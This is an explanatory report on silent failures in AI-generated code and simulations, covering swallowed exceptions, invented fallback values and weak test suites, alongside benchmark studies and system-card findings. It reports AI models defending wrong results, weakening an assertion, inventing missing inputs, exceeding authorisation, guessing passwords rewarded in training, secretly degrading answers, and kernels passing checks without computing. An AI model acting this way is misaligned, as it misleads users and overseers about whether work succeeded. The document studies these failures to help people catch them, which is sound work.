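The researcher questioned the result three times, and each time Claude defended it with more detailed arguments about the relative speeds of reaction and transport. The usual signs were good, since the run converged, coverage stayed between 0 and 1, and mass balanced nearly to machine precision. Only a term-by-term comparison with published equations revealed the faults, which also included a hard-coded methane concentration and a molar mass in the wrong units.

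Chiang and He also repeated the staged development with four instructions drawn from the literature. The number of prompts needed for the last stage fell from 23 to 2 with GPT and from 11 to 4 with Claude. These drops are less impressive than they sound, because one of the instructions gave the correct form of the methane equation, and the same person ran every version and may have learned along the way. The instructions also didn't prevent the worst episode, since Claude defended the wrong coverage in a version that included them. The study covers one simulation and one operator, who also classified the errors, and the version of GPT changed partway through. It shows that these failures can happen to a careful beginner but doesn't measure how often they do.

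### Conservation laws, limiting cases and stage gates

The checks that would have caught these errors don't require knowing the right answer in advance. Under a *conservation law*, a quantity such as the energy of the spring must not change. A *limiting case* is a simplified version of the problem with an obvious answer. For the methane, Chiang and He recommend switching off all surface reactions. The fraction should then be the same at both ends of the tube. If it differs by more than 0.01 percent, the transport equation is wrong, whatever explanation the assistant offers. A rough hand calculation can also reveal errors. Dividing the number of sites on the copper by the deposition rate gives the time graphene needs to cover it, and a simulation in which this happens more than ten times faster needs an audit.

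Each of these checks can also pass a wrong simulation:

| Check | Error it finds | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of the spring stays constant | Explicit Euler's drift | A wrong value of ω |
| Methane is constant without reactions | Density missing from the transport equation | A wrong deposition rate |
| Coverage time agrees with a hand calculation | Coverage 200 times too fast | Coverage twice too fast |
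| Inlet speed agrees with a hand calculation | 14.6 instead of 3.45 m/s | A wrong equation further on |

A heat balance catches neither mistake in the rod, because the heat leaving equals the heat supplied in all three versions. A symmetry check catches the missing right-hand entry, because half the heat should leave through each end and in that version it all leaves through the left. The rod with k = 1 passes both checks, and only the formula for the hottest point reveals its mistake. In the particle simulation, checking conservation of momentum would reveal the stale grid, because the neighbour search can miss one particle of a pair but find the other, so the force between them acts on only one.

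A *stage gate* is a rule that work can't move to the next stage until the current one passes its checks. Gates keep an error from reaching later stages only if the checks cover it. The gate for the third stage of the graphene project didn't check absolute speed. The simulation that was 200 times too fast also passed the last stage's limits on coverage and mass balance. Chiang and He later added the check on coverage time to their recommended procedure.

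A conservation law used to check a simulation has to apply to the system being simulated. *Perceptual Self-Reflection in Agentic Physics Simulation Code Generation* (Shende and Camburn, 2026) describes an automatic validator that rejected a correct simulation of reacting chemicals for not conserving energy, even though that system loses energy by design.

### Using models to check simulations

Shende and Camburn's system writes an animation in Python, captures eight frames and has a vision model score them against a list of criteria, such as whether a wave moves smoothly from left to right. If the score is too low, the system revises the code and tries again. Each animation costs about $0.20, and the average score across seven scenarios was 91 percent.

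That score comes from the validator itself, so it can't show how often the validator is wrong. There was also no controlled comparison with code generated in a single attempt. The method caught visually obvious failures but had trouble with slow changes, and at first rejected one gradually evolving flow as "static". Eight frames would probably not reveal a spring whose swing is half a percent too wide, or a dip in methane that looks exactly like the effect of a chemical reaction.

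In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) collected 32 short Python programs that simulate heat, waves and fluids, and made a faulty copy of each, for example by flipping a sign. Eight open-weight models then saw the code, the equation, the numerical output and a text description of the same system, and had to say whether one of the four disagreed with the rest. The models reported a disagreement in 63 percent of the cases where the code was faulty, but also in 47 percent of the cases where there was no disagreement. Faulty code was the hardest planted error to detect, and the models often blamed the correct numerical output instead.

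Newer commercial models did much better on a simpler task, judging whether a program was physically valid. With high reasoning effort, Gemini 3.7 Flash was right 93 percent of the time just from reading the code, and running it added about two points. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained up to nine points from running the code. But when Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly rejected a program at its higher reasoning setting, its explanation missed every real defect 31 percent of the time, and a repair based on such an explanation would change the wrong line. Gemini 3.7 Flash always identified at least one real defect.

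The 93 percent figure probably doesn't apply to errors like those in MooseBench. The programs behind it were textbook examples, and their planted faults often made values grow without limit or become NaN. A simulated rod that settles at 40 °C instead of 10 °C shows neither symptom, so a model can detect the error only by comparing the result with what the user asked for.

### Replicating an existing simulation

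Sometimes a trusted version does exist, because the task is to rewrite a published simulation in another language. *Can Large Language Models Implement Agent-Based Models?* (Fachada, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) used such a simulation to measure errors in versions written by language models. It is an *agent-based model*, which simulates many individuals following simple rules, and it has predators, prey and food on a grid. Each language model received the complete specification and was asked six times to implement it in Python.

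The first test was a run of five steps. Programs that passed went on to 30 runs of 4,000 steps under each of two sets of parameters, and the researchers statistically compared population sizes and energy levels with those from the original. Of the 35 programs that got this far, 20 matched the original. All 35 had run without errors and returned output in the right format, so the five-step test alone would not have caught the 15 that didn't match.

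Three of the 15 matched the original under the first set of parameters and failed only under the second, which produces denser populations and more encounters between animals. Someone who tested them under the first set alone would have had good statistical evidence that they were correct.

The language models in this study date from mid-2025 or earlier. The best of them, GPT-4.1, got all six attempts right, and current models would presumably do better overall. But the tested models had an unusually complete specification, and published descriptions often leave out details.

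*A Dual-LLM Supervised Workflow for Replicating Agent-based Models* (Crooks, 2026) reports a more recent replication that used stage gates. One instance of GPT-5.4 planned and reviewed the work, another wrote the code, and a person approved each phase against criteria for that phase. The team then ran the old and new versions with 729 parameter combinations and ten random seeds for each, simulating 1,800 days per run. Both versions showed the same broad patterns, which is a looser standard than the statistical match Fachada and colleagues required. There was no replication done the ordinary way for comparison, so it's unclear how much the gates contributed.

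## Errors that are swallowed and replaced with invented values

The faulty simulations ran to completion without any operation failing. In other programs, an operation fails, but the code discards the error and substitutes a made-up value for the missing one. If the program doesn't report the substitution, the made-up value is a *silent fallback*.

Suppose the bookshop's program looks up what the shop pays its supplier for each book:

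```python
def get_cost(isbn):
    return float(supplier.lookup(isbn)["cost"])
```

If the supplier renames the field `cost` to `unit_cost` for some books, the program stops with `KeyError: 'cost'`, which names the problem. The owner asks a coding agent to stop the crashes and gets this:

```python
def get_cost(isbn):
    try:
        return float(supplier.lookup(isbn)["cost"])
    except Exception:
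        return 0.0
```

An *exception* is Python's signal that an operation has failed, and the `except` block, or handler, is the code that runs in response. This handler is too broad. It catches the error caused by the renamed field, but it would also catch a network timeout or the error from a misspelt variable name in the line above.

Suppose the shop has 20 cookbooks that cost €15 each and sell for €25, and the lookup fails for four of them. The program averages the margins on all 20 books and offers a discount of half that average.

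| Step | Correct | With four failed lookups |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | €15 | €15 for 16 books, €0 for four |
| Margin | €10 | €10 for 16 books, €25 for four |
| Average margin | €10 | €13 |
| Discounted price | €20 | €18.50 |

An average margin of €13 doesn't look suspicious, as a cost of zero or a margin equal to the full price would, because the shop would get the same figure if every cookbook cost €12. At the resulting price of €18.50, the shop earns €3.50 on each cookbook instead of €5. The price doesn't show that any lookups failed, and the handler kept no record of the failures.

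A default value causes the same problem with less code. `row.get("cost", 0)` returns zero when the field is missing, and there is no exception handler to alert a reader. A realistic placeholder such as €12.50 is worse than zero, because a check for impossible costs would not catch it. Returning `None`, Python's empty value, would have been safer, because subtracting it from the price raises an error at the next step.

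The line `assert cost > 0` would have stopped the program at the first zero, unless somebody removed or weakened it to get the program running. A programmer describes such a case in a Hacker News discussion reproduced on the site frontpage. GPT-5.2 was supposed to debug an assertion that failed with one compiler but not another. After several wrong explanations, it rewrote the assertion so it no longer checked the same thing, and confidently justified the change. It found the cause only when the programmer made it identify the exact difference in the compiled code.

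### Suppressed errors in generated applications

While building its test applications, DAPLab concluded that agents repeatedly suppress errors rather than tell users about them. Its two clearest examples come from a journal app with a button that summarizes the day's entry. In one, the request failed and the code wrote the error to the browser's developer console, which most users never open, while the page kept showing "Generating…".

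In the other example, the agent used a placeholder for an outside service's access key instead of asking for the real one. The call failed, and the app displayed a fixed text beginning "Today was a good day…". A user who waits long enough will realise that the first version is broken, but a user whose day had been good might not notice that the second is broken too.

Broad exception handlers are common in AI-written code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), a study of such code in real projects, counted 41,374 of them, or 8.5 percent of the issues it found. That count is an upper limit on silent fallbacks of this type, because a broad handler may still report the error. One of the study's examples is a bare `except: pass`, which catches every error and does nothing. Undefined variables were among the most common correctness problems in the study, and a broad handler could hide the errors they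 cause.

Some generated code makes broad handlers harder to avoid. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, often threw Java's generic `Exception` rather than a specific one. Code that handles such an exception then has to catch all other exceptions too.

Models also make the opposite mistake of leaving out error handling. *A Preliminary Study on the Robustness of Code Generation* (2025) compared the output of four models with human-written code and rated an average of 43.1 percent of the models' code as less robust. Missing error handling was one of the patterns, but the gap was larger for conditions, such as a check on a value before using it. A missing condition can let a bad value through, whereas a missing handler usually leads to a visible crash. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) found 364 problems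 that AI-generated changes introduced into 66 build files, the scripts that turn source code into a finished program, and 63 of those problems were missing error handling. None of these counts shows that models write broad handlers more often than people do.

### The missing-column test

In January 2026, Jamie Twiss argued in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that AI coding assistants were getting worse, because newer models were more prone to silent failures. His main evidence was a small experiment, and the discussion on frontpage quotes its central details. He gave each model a few lines of Python that read a data file and then used a column, `index_value`, that the file did not contain. He asked the model to fix the error and return only the completed code.

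No change to the code could supply the missing data, so Twiss considered a refusal the best answer and code that would help him find the problem the second best. GPT-4 gave a useful answer in all ten runs. In three of them, it explained that the column was probably missing, despite the instruction to return only code.

Some newer models, including GPT-5, instead used the row index, the number that Python's pandas library gives each row, counting from 0 by default. The program then ran and filled its new column with numbers, but they depended only on the order of the rows. Sorting the file differently would have changed the values.

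Ten runs give some evidence about GPT-4's reliability on this prompt, because if its true success rate were only 74 percent, it would have had about a 5 percent chance of succeeding ten times in a row. But Twiss tested only one task, so, as several readers pointed out, the result can't be generalised to coding as a whole.

Others objected that the prompt required a fix for something no code could fix and prohibited an explanation, so GPT-4 earned part of its score by disobeying. They argued that GPT-5 did worse because it follows instructions more strictly, and that a realistic user would have asked for a plan first. One reader who made a similar argument conceded that code raising a more specific error would have been a better answer. Such code would also have obeyed the instruction, so the prompt did not force any model to invent data.

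A model that can recognise a failing program may still answer as though the program runs if the prompt doesn't mention exceptions. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) had models predict the results of short programs. When the program would raise an exception, GPT-5.2 was right about 15 percent of the time with a standard prompt that didn't mention exceptions, and about 81 percent of the time with an added instruction and example about them. Gemini improved from 49 to 98 percent.

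*Are AI Code Assistants Getting Better or Worse* (2026), a teacher's blog post, accepts the conclusion of Twiss's article and recommends that students learn to spot missing error handling, but it adds no new test. LeadDev reports a separate complaint, based on 6,852 Claude Code session files, that the agent had begun editing files before reading enough of them. The complaint dates from the period in which Anthropic found several faulty changes to Claude Code, including the one that erased earlier reasoning, so it isn't good evidence that newer models themselves are worse.

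### Results from the laboratories' system cards

In its June 2026 *system card* for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the tests run on the model, Anthropic describes a test similar to Twiss's. The model receives a small program and a dataset with a planted flaw, and has to analyse the data. In one case, an existing script used `u.get("age", 0)`, which recorded an age of 0 for users whose age was missing.

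The script counted the missing ages of two of the 42 users as zero and gave a mean of 35.24. The mean of the other 40 ages is 37. Claude Opus 4.8 corrected the script, explained that this went slightly beyond the request and told the user how to undo it. The newer Mythos 5 kept the zeros as the script's "convention", but said that they lowered the results and offered to change the line. Both models noticed the flaw in every case in this set, but Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was less explicit about such defects and less likely to fix them.

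The newer model, Mythos 5, was clearly worse on another test. The prompts referred to something missing, such as an attachment the user had forgotten to include, and the model was supposed to ask for it. Mythos 5 invented the material in 18 percent of cases, compared with 9 percent for Opus 4.8 and 6 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic connects this with a greater readiness to attempt an answer, which had also raised the number of knowledge questions the model got right.

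The next version, Mythos 5.1, reversed some of this. It invents inputs significantly less often than earlier models and makes fewer false claims to have finished a task, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September. Anthropic also screened training episodes for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. On a shared set of tasks, it flagged 0.59 percent of episodes for Opus 4.6 and 0.18 percent for Mythos 5.1. The screening flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

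OpenAI tested whether models exceed their authorisation when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time when run without its production safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. Exceeding authorisation differs from making up a value, but here too the newer model did better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings.

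These results don't support a steady decline, although none of them repeats Twiss's test. They mostly measure whether the model describes its own work honestly, and an honest model can still write a program that reports false results. *The model will tell you it worked when it didn’t* (Leth, 2026) describes a website feature that notified search engines of changed pages and displayed how many it had submitted. The feature counted its attempts correctly, but the service was rejecting all of them. Leth reviewed a quarter's notes and found three features whose success messages had the same defect.

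### Rewards for code that runs

The usual explanation for silent fallbacks is that training rewards them. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a coding task gives one point if the program passes its tests, but the data the program needs are missing. A program that stops with a clear error scores zero, while one that invents a value scores a point if the tests accept it. Inventing a value therefore scores higher on average, even if the tests rarely accept it.

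If a rejected invention loses c points, inventing a value raises the expected score only when p, the probability that the tests accept it, is greater than c/(1 + c). With a one-point penalty, the tests would have to accept more than half of the inventions. Weak tests therefore encourage guessing even when wrong answers are penalized.

The best evidence that such incentives affect models comes from a different kind of task, operating a computer. Anthropic found that some of its training exercises for this opened with a login screen but supplied no password, and rewarded models that got past it by guessing. When the company tested its models in other environments that had not shown this problem in training, every model tried to guess or otherwise obtain credentials in every task. An audit flagged around half of the computer-use environments as rewarding or allowing such shortcuts, and Anthropic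 temporarily removed those environments from future training.

This shows that training rewarded guessing and that the same behaviour appeared elsewhere. The training exercises probably caused that behaviour, but this is unproven because Anthropic had no otherwise identical model trained without them. None of these studies directly tested whether the explanation for guessed passwords also applies to default values in code.

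Twiss proposed a different explanation, in which assistants learned from the suggestions users accepted, and a growing number of inexperienced programmers accepted code that had safety checks turned off or produced plausible but useless data. His experiment can't show this, because it measured what the models did, not why. A reader on frontpage replied that laboratories know where their data comes from and can filter it. Another said that some projects that collect human feedback for training reject any answer containing a refusal, which would have a similar effect, but gave no documents to support this.

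*Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* suggests a cause unrelated to rewards. Choosing a specific exception to catch requires knowing how the whole application handles errors, and a model that sees only part of the code may not know this. Models presumably also learned to use broad handlers from the human-written code they trained on. These explanations are compatible, and no one has measured how much each contributes.

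### When a fallback is right

Some failures shouldn't stop a program. If the supplier's server is down for a minute, yesterday's cost is a reasonable substitute, provided the program declares it, logs it and counts it:

```python
def get_cost(isbn):
    try:
        return float(supplier.lookup(isbn)["cost"]), "live"
    except TimeoutError:
        log.warning("cost lookup timed out: %s", isbn)
        fallbacks["cost"] += 1
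        return last_known[isbn], "last known"
```

The handler catches only timeouts, so a renamed field still stops the program. The label "last known" stays with the value, so the page that sets discounts can show that four of its 20 costs are old, and the log records which four.

The shop can use the count to tell when a tolerable fault has become serious. If one lookup in 200 normally times out, independently of the others, four or more failures among 20 books would happen by chance about three times in a million. After that many failures, the program should stop setting discounts until someone has checked the connection.

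Leaving out any one of these precautions can make the others ineffective. DAPLab's journal app logged its error but did not show it to the user. Leth's website kept a count, but of requests sent rather than requests accepted.

The distinction between visible and silent failures also came up when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the model passed restricted biology and cybersecurity requests to a weaker model and notified the user. Under another restriction, which Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, it gave deliberately weakened answers without telling the user. Critics objected that a tool should either do what the user asks or openly refuse. Without a notice, a user may build on the weakened answer instead of looking for help elsewhere.

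The shop has no earlier cost for a new book, so `last_known[isbn]` raises a `KeyError` and the program stops before pricing the book.

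## Why test suites pass

A *test suite* is the set of tests that a project runs after each change. The pricing function that turned failed lookups into costs of zero would pass many suites, because tests usually replace the supplier with a stand-in that always replies correctly. Most of the other faulty programs described so far could also pass, because the tests may stop too early, start from a clean state, check only the form of the result, or be based on the same misunderstanding as the code.

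### Tests that end before the fault appears

Suppose a fault occurs only when two orders arrive in the same millisecond, and each operation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering it. A test that performs n operations misses the fault with probability (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

| Operations | Chance of seeing no failure | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 1 |
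| 30,000 | 5.0% | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | less than 1 in 10⁴³ | 100 |

If a fault occurs on average once in 10,000 operations, a 100-operation test passes 99 times out of 100, but a service that handles a million operations will almost certainly fail, probably about 100 times. A test needs about 3/p operations to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a fault with probability p per operation, or about 30,000 in this case.

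Running the short test 300 times would be just as good only if its inputs varied, because with fixed inputs it repeats the same 100 operations each time. When the inputs are random, the test fails about once in 100 runs and then usually passes when someone runs it again. Programmers call such a test *flaky* and may be tempted to blame the test instead of the code.

The calculation also assumes that each operation is independent of the ones before it, but many delayed failures depend on something that builds up over many operations. A program that leaks open files fails when it reaches its limit of 1,024, so a test that leaks 100 files and then exits will pass no matter how many times it runs. The simulation with the stale grid had lost only one neighbour pair in 400 after ten steps. Finding such faults takes a single long run, such as a soak test.

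### Tests that start from a clean state

Good practice is for each test to create its own data, so that its result doesn't depend on which tests ran before it. This makes failures easier to trace, but it also removes the history that derived state needs in order to become stale. Here are two tests for the cached delivery fee:

```python
def test_first_fee():
    db.set_fee("FR", 5)
    assert delivery_fee("FR") == 5

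def test_new_fee():
    db.set_fee("FR", 7)
    assert delivery_fee("FR") == 7
```

If both run in this order in the same process, the second one fails because the cache still holds €5. That is the real bug, but it looks like one test interfering with another. A common remedy is to call `delivery_fee.cache_clear()` before each test. Both tests then pass, and the shop goes on charging the old fee, because nothing in the running program clears the cache. A test that changes the fee between two calls would keep failing until someone fixed the program itself:

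```python
def test_fee_change():
    db.set_fee("FR", 5)
    delivery_fee("FR")
    db.set_fee("FR", 7)
    assert delivery_fee("FR") == 7
```

Leftover state can also make a wrong program look correct. KernelBench is a benchmark in which AI models write *kernels*, small programs that run on a graphics processor. A checker compares each kernel's output with that of a trusted reference program. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes kernels that appeared correct although they computed nothing. The checker read their output from the same memory as the reference program's output, so it compared the correct answer with itself.

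A generated kernel can pass a correctness check without computing the answer because programs usually release memory without erasing it. If the kernel requests a block of the same size as the one that held the correct answer, it may get that block with the answer still in it. Filling the block with an impossible value before the kernel runs would expose a kernel that leaves it unchanged. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that Sakana AI, whose system generated kernels, admitted in February 2025 that a memory flaw in its checking code had let the system avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

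### Tests that check form instead of value

A test can run a faulty line and still pass if it doesn't check what the line did. The following test covers the bookshop's import function, which forgets to update the total value and the search index:

```python
def test_import():
    shop = Shop()
    shop.import_list([(1, "Emma", 8), (2, "Persuasion", 7)])
    assert shop.count == 2
    assert isinstance(shop.value, int)
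    assert shop.index is not None
```

The test passes because the value is an integer and the index exists, but the value is 0 instead of 15 and the index is empty. The test runs every line of `import_list`, so a tool that measures *coverage*, the share of lines that the tests run, would report 100 percent for this function. Changing the second assertion to `shop.value == 15` makes the test fail.

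Speed tests can be just as uninformative. Qi and colleagues studied performance fixes by coding agents and found that only 11 percent included a performance test or benchmark. One agent sped up a function that handles lists of paths and added a test requiring it to process 100 paths within 100 milliseconds. The old code took about 41 microseconds, so the test passes with or without the fix and would fail only if the code became more than 2,000 times slower. Running a new test on the old code reveals this kind of mistake, because a test that passes on both versions is no evidence that the fix worked.

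### Working code that stays insecure

Functional tests can also leave out security requirements entirely. An insecure program may produce the same output as a secure one when the input is harmless.

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, a study from Tampere University in Finland, confirmed 170 silent failures in 1,030 runs, all of them patches that worked but were insecure. Seven agent frameworks each attempted 150 Python tasks that involved writing secure code or repairing a known vulnerability. The total of 1,030 excludes 20 runs that produced no valid output. The researchers set aside patches that failed to parse or failed the available functional checks. They examined the rest with a security scanner and a risk score, which rises, for example, when user input and a dangerous command occur in the same patch. These checks flagged 252 patches, which the researchers reviewed by hand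 to confirm the 170 failures.

| Category | Cases | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 82 | The agent left out a necessary protection |
| Introduction | 52 | The repair added a new weakness |
| Inadequacy | 36 | The agent added a protection that an attacker can get around |

In one case of omission, the original program built a shell command from external input, so an attacker could inject their own commands. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The patch passed because the tests used only harmless input.

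Four of the frameworks divide the work among several agents, such as a planner, an engineer and a reviewer. They produced 115 of the 170 failures. A reviewer was active in most of those cases but rarely flagged the weakness. In one task, the planner forgot to restrict file access to a safe folder, and the engineer followed the plan. The reviewer checked that the requested functions were complete and approved the result.

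Every agent in the study ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the rates may be quite different for current agents. The figure of 170 in 1,030 is also not an estimate of how common such failures are in general, because the researchers chose some tasks to find more examples of particular patterns, and their scanner would have missed some weaknesses.

Using one model throughout may also explain why the reviewers were so ineffective, because they could have had the same blind spots as the agents whose work they checked. In 107 of the 170 cases, at least three frameworks left the same type of weakness in the same task. The shared prompts and the tasks could also have caused this overlap.

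### Tests that repeat the code's misreading

When a model writes both a program and its tests, the tests can miss the same cases the program misses. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, measured this with eight small Python tasks whose short descriptions left out special cases. One task was to limit a number to a range from `lo` to `hi`, and its description didn't say what to do if `lo` was larger than `hi`.

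Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 48 programs, of which 30 were faulty. Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests without seeing the programs. The number of faulty programs its tests caught depended on its instructions:

| What the test writer received | Caught, of 30 |
|---|---|
| The short description | 0 |
| The same, with twice as many tests | 3 |
| The description and a request to plan the cases first | 2 |
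| The description and a reminder to test invalid and unusual input | 18 |
| The description and the full rules in a paragraph | 27 |
| The description and the full rules as a list | 30 |

Doubling the number of tests hardly helped, because most of the extra tests also covered ordinary cases. Having a different model write the tests wasn't enough either. Haiku had written half of the 48 programs, and the tests Sonnet wrote from the short description caught none of the faulty ones.

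A wrong test can even damage a program. In a later task, the program had to write a duration as text, leaving out any unit that was zero, so one hour became "1h". The test writer didn't know this rule and expected "1h 0m 0s". When the model repaired the program to satisfy the tests, it worked toward the wrong answer.

The perfect score in the last row depended on rules that the researchers had written themselves and that covered the special cases. When they removed the rules about invalid input, the tests caught only six of the 30 faulty programs. In eight tasks where the algorithm was the hard part, the models made no mistakes, so the method had nothing to catch. The experiment is good evidence about requirements that nobody wrote down, but not about other kinds of error.

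A test writer that sees the code may mistake its bugs for intended behaviour. For *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) gave 11 models 318 faulty methods from Java projects, with the surrounding code, and asked for tests. One method was supposed to compare two pieces of text by their content, but it returned "not equal" if the same letters were stored in two different types of object. A model wrote a test that required this wrong answer. Such a test passes until somebody fixes the bug, then fails.

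On average, 3.8 percent of the tests written from faulty code confirmed the bug in this way, and 3.0 percent exposed it. When the models saw the corrected code instead, 0.5 percent of their tests confirmed the bug and 8.5 percent exposed it. Most tests did neither. About 94 percent of the tests that passed on the faulty code also passed on the corrected code, so they could not distinguish the two versions. Tests that miss the bug are therefore a larger problem than tests that confirm it.

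Zhao and colleagues had the model first describe what the method should do, then write tests from that description without the code. This raised the average number of methods with at least one bug-finding test from about 45 to about 73 of the 318. The models date from 2025.

### The same wrong patch five times

Repeating a task doesn't necessarily correct a model's misreading of it. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta ran four models five times on each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects.

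| Model | Runs that submitted a patch | Runs that solved the task | Tasks with five wrong patches | Silent semantic failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 | 16% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 | 80% |

The silent semantic failure rate is the share of unsuccessful runs that belong to tasks with five wrong patches:

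rate = 5 × (tasks with five patches, none correct) / (all unsuccessful runs)

GPT-5 failed in 139 of its 250 runs, so its rate is 5 × 19/139, or 68 percent. Gemini's rate is much lower, partly because it often submitted nothing when it failed, so the user could at least see that the task wasn't finished.

If every GPT-5 run had the same 44 percent chance of success, all five runs would fail with a probability of 0.556⁵, or about 5 percent. That would be two or three of the 50 tasks, but all five runs failed on 19. Part of the difference is because some tasks are harder than others, but GPT-5's wrong patches for each task were also much alike. Their similarity in meaning averaged 0.85 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.53 for patches from unrelated tasks. Some similarity is inevitable, since all five patches try to fix the same bug in the same program.

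A task from the astronomy library Astropy gives clearer evidence of a shared misreading. The correct fix removed an automatic data conversion. In all five runs, Claude kept the conversion and worked on a warning about a future change. GPT-5 made the same mistake.

Monitoring that checks only for completion would miss these failures, but every patch failed the projects' own tests. Those tests came from the developers' fixes, however, and a newly reported bug often has no test yet. An agent that misread the Astropy report and wrote its own test would probably check for the warning, and its wrong patch would pass.

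Mehta tried two changes to the prompt. With the first, the agent had to state its understanding of the bug and its plan before editing. Claude's success rate went from 65.2 to 64.8 percent and GPT-5's from 44.4 to 46.0 percent. With the second, GPT-5 had to write a failing test first. Its success rate was then 44.0 percent, although the number of tasks with five wrong patches fell from 19 to 16. Writing a test first may have helped so little because a test based on a misreading of the bug can fail before the wrong edit and pass after it.

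In another experiment, Mehta applied the correct fix to ten tasks before the agents started, but still gave them the original bug report. The right response was to submit no change. All four models changed the code in most of their runs, from 60 percent for GPT-5 up to 90 percent. Tests for the original bug already pass before such an edit, so they fail only if the edit breaks something they check.

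### Plausible patches in benchmarks

A *plausible patch* is a code change that passes the available tests, whether or not it is correct. SWE-bench Verified is useful for finding plausible patches that are wrong, because each task includes the developers' own fix for comparison. Its tests are weak because developers wrote them to check that fix, not to catch every wrong alternative.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined plausible patches from three tools. The benchmark ran only the test files that the developers had changed along with their fix. When the researchers ran each project's full test suite, 7.8 percent of the plausible patches failed. They also had a language model write tests to distinguish each patch from the developers' fix, and 29.6 percent of the patches behaved differently. A difference is not always an error,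 since bug reports often leave details open. The researchers inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand and found that 28.6 percent were certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11 percent of all plausible patches are incorrect.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, an algebra library. In a certain mode, creating a point with ordinary coordinates raised a false error that imaginary coordinates were not permitted. The patch turned off the check in that mode. This removed the false error but also allowed coordinates that really were imaginary, and the benchmark's tests did not include any.

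*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found a higher rate in a larger sample of 11,041 plausible patches from the benchmark's 30 highest-ranked agents. Its strengthened tests rejected 2,184 patches (19.8 percent). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, which put it in fifth place. In one task, the correct fix converted a password to text before passing it to another program. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

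The researchers strengthened the tests in stages. The first tests they added rejected at least one patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for relevant lines that had not yet run raised this only to 198. They then had a model write deliberately wrong patches meant to pass the existing tests, and adding tests to reject those patches raised the number to 251. Tests written to reject specific wrong patches are evidently much better at exposing mistakes than tests written to run more lines.

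Stronger tests can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 tasks required details specific to the developers' fix, and they corrected those tests before calculating the final results. Without these tasks, the new tests would still reject 1,683 patches, or 15 percent of the total.

The original tests also sometimes reject sound patches. In *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 900 attempts by three models, of which 243 failed. In 40 of the failures, they judged the patch to be sound and the tests too rigid. For example, Gemini passed an option to Python as two items, `-X` and `utf8`, but the test required the equivalent single item, `-Xutf8`.

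Wrong acceptances are probably still more common than wrong rejections. If a fifth of the 657 successful attempts were actually incorrect, as in the *SWE-ABS* sample, there would be about 130 wrong acceptances, compared with 40 wrong rejections.

Project maintainers judge code on more than whether it passes tests. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-generated patches, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They approved only 68 percent of the human patches that the projects had accepted, so METR used that rate as a baseline to adjust its results. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

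Some of the rejected patches were silent failures that broke other code or did not solve the problem, but others only had poor style. The agents also could not revise their work after feedback, whereas human contributors normally can. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Newer and harder benchmarks still have weak tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. Many of these had overly strict tests or unclear instructions. Human reviewers named tests that let incomplete fixes pass as the most common problem in 9.4 percent of all tasks, while OpenAI's agent-assisted review put the figure at 4.1 percent. When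 Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, agents' scores fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points, slightly more than the 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified.

Weak tests do more harm in training, where they can reward wrong patches. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) identified 484 wrong patches that passed the tests in SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. It found them with scripts that demonstrated the errors, and new tests based on those scripts rejected 264 of the patches.

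To avoid overly strict tests, the researchers kept a new test only if every other passing patch that they had not found to be wrong also passed it. They could not add any tests for 81 of the 224 affected tasks, most often because every passing patch except the developers' own was wrong.

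## Why reviewers miss the defect

Many projects rely on code review to catch what their tests miss. Reviewers usually read the *diff*, which shows the lines that a change adds or removes and a few unchanged lines around them. A missing refresh does not appear in the diff, and the code that would reveal its absence is often in an unchanged file.

### A six-line change

Suppose a game keeps its units in a grid so that each unit can find others nearby, like the particles in the earlier simulation. A coding agent adds this function to `world.py`:

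```diff
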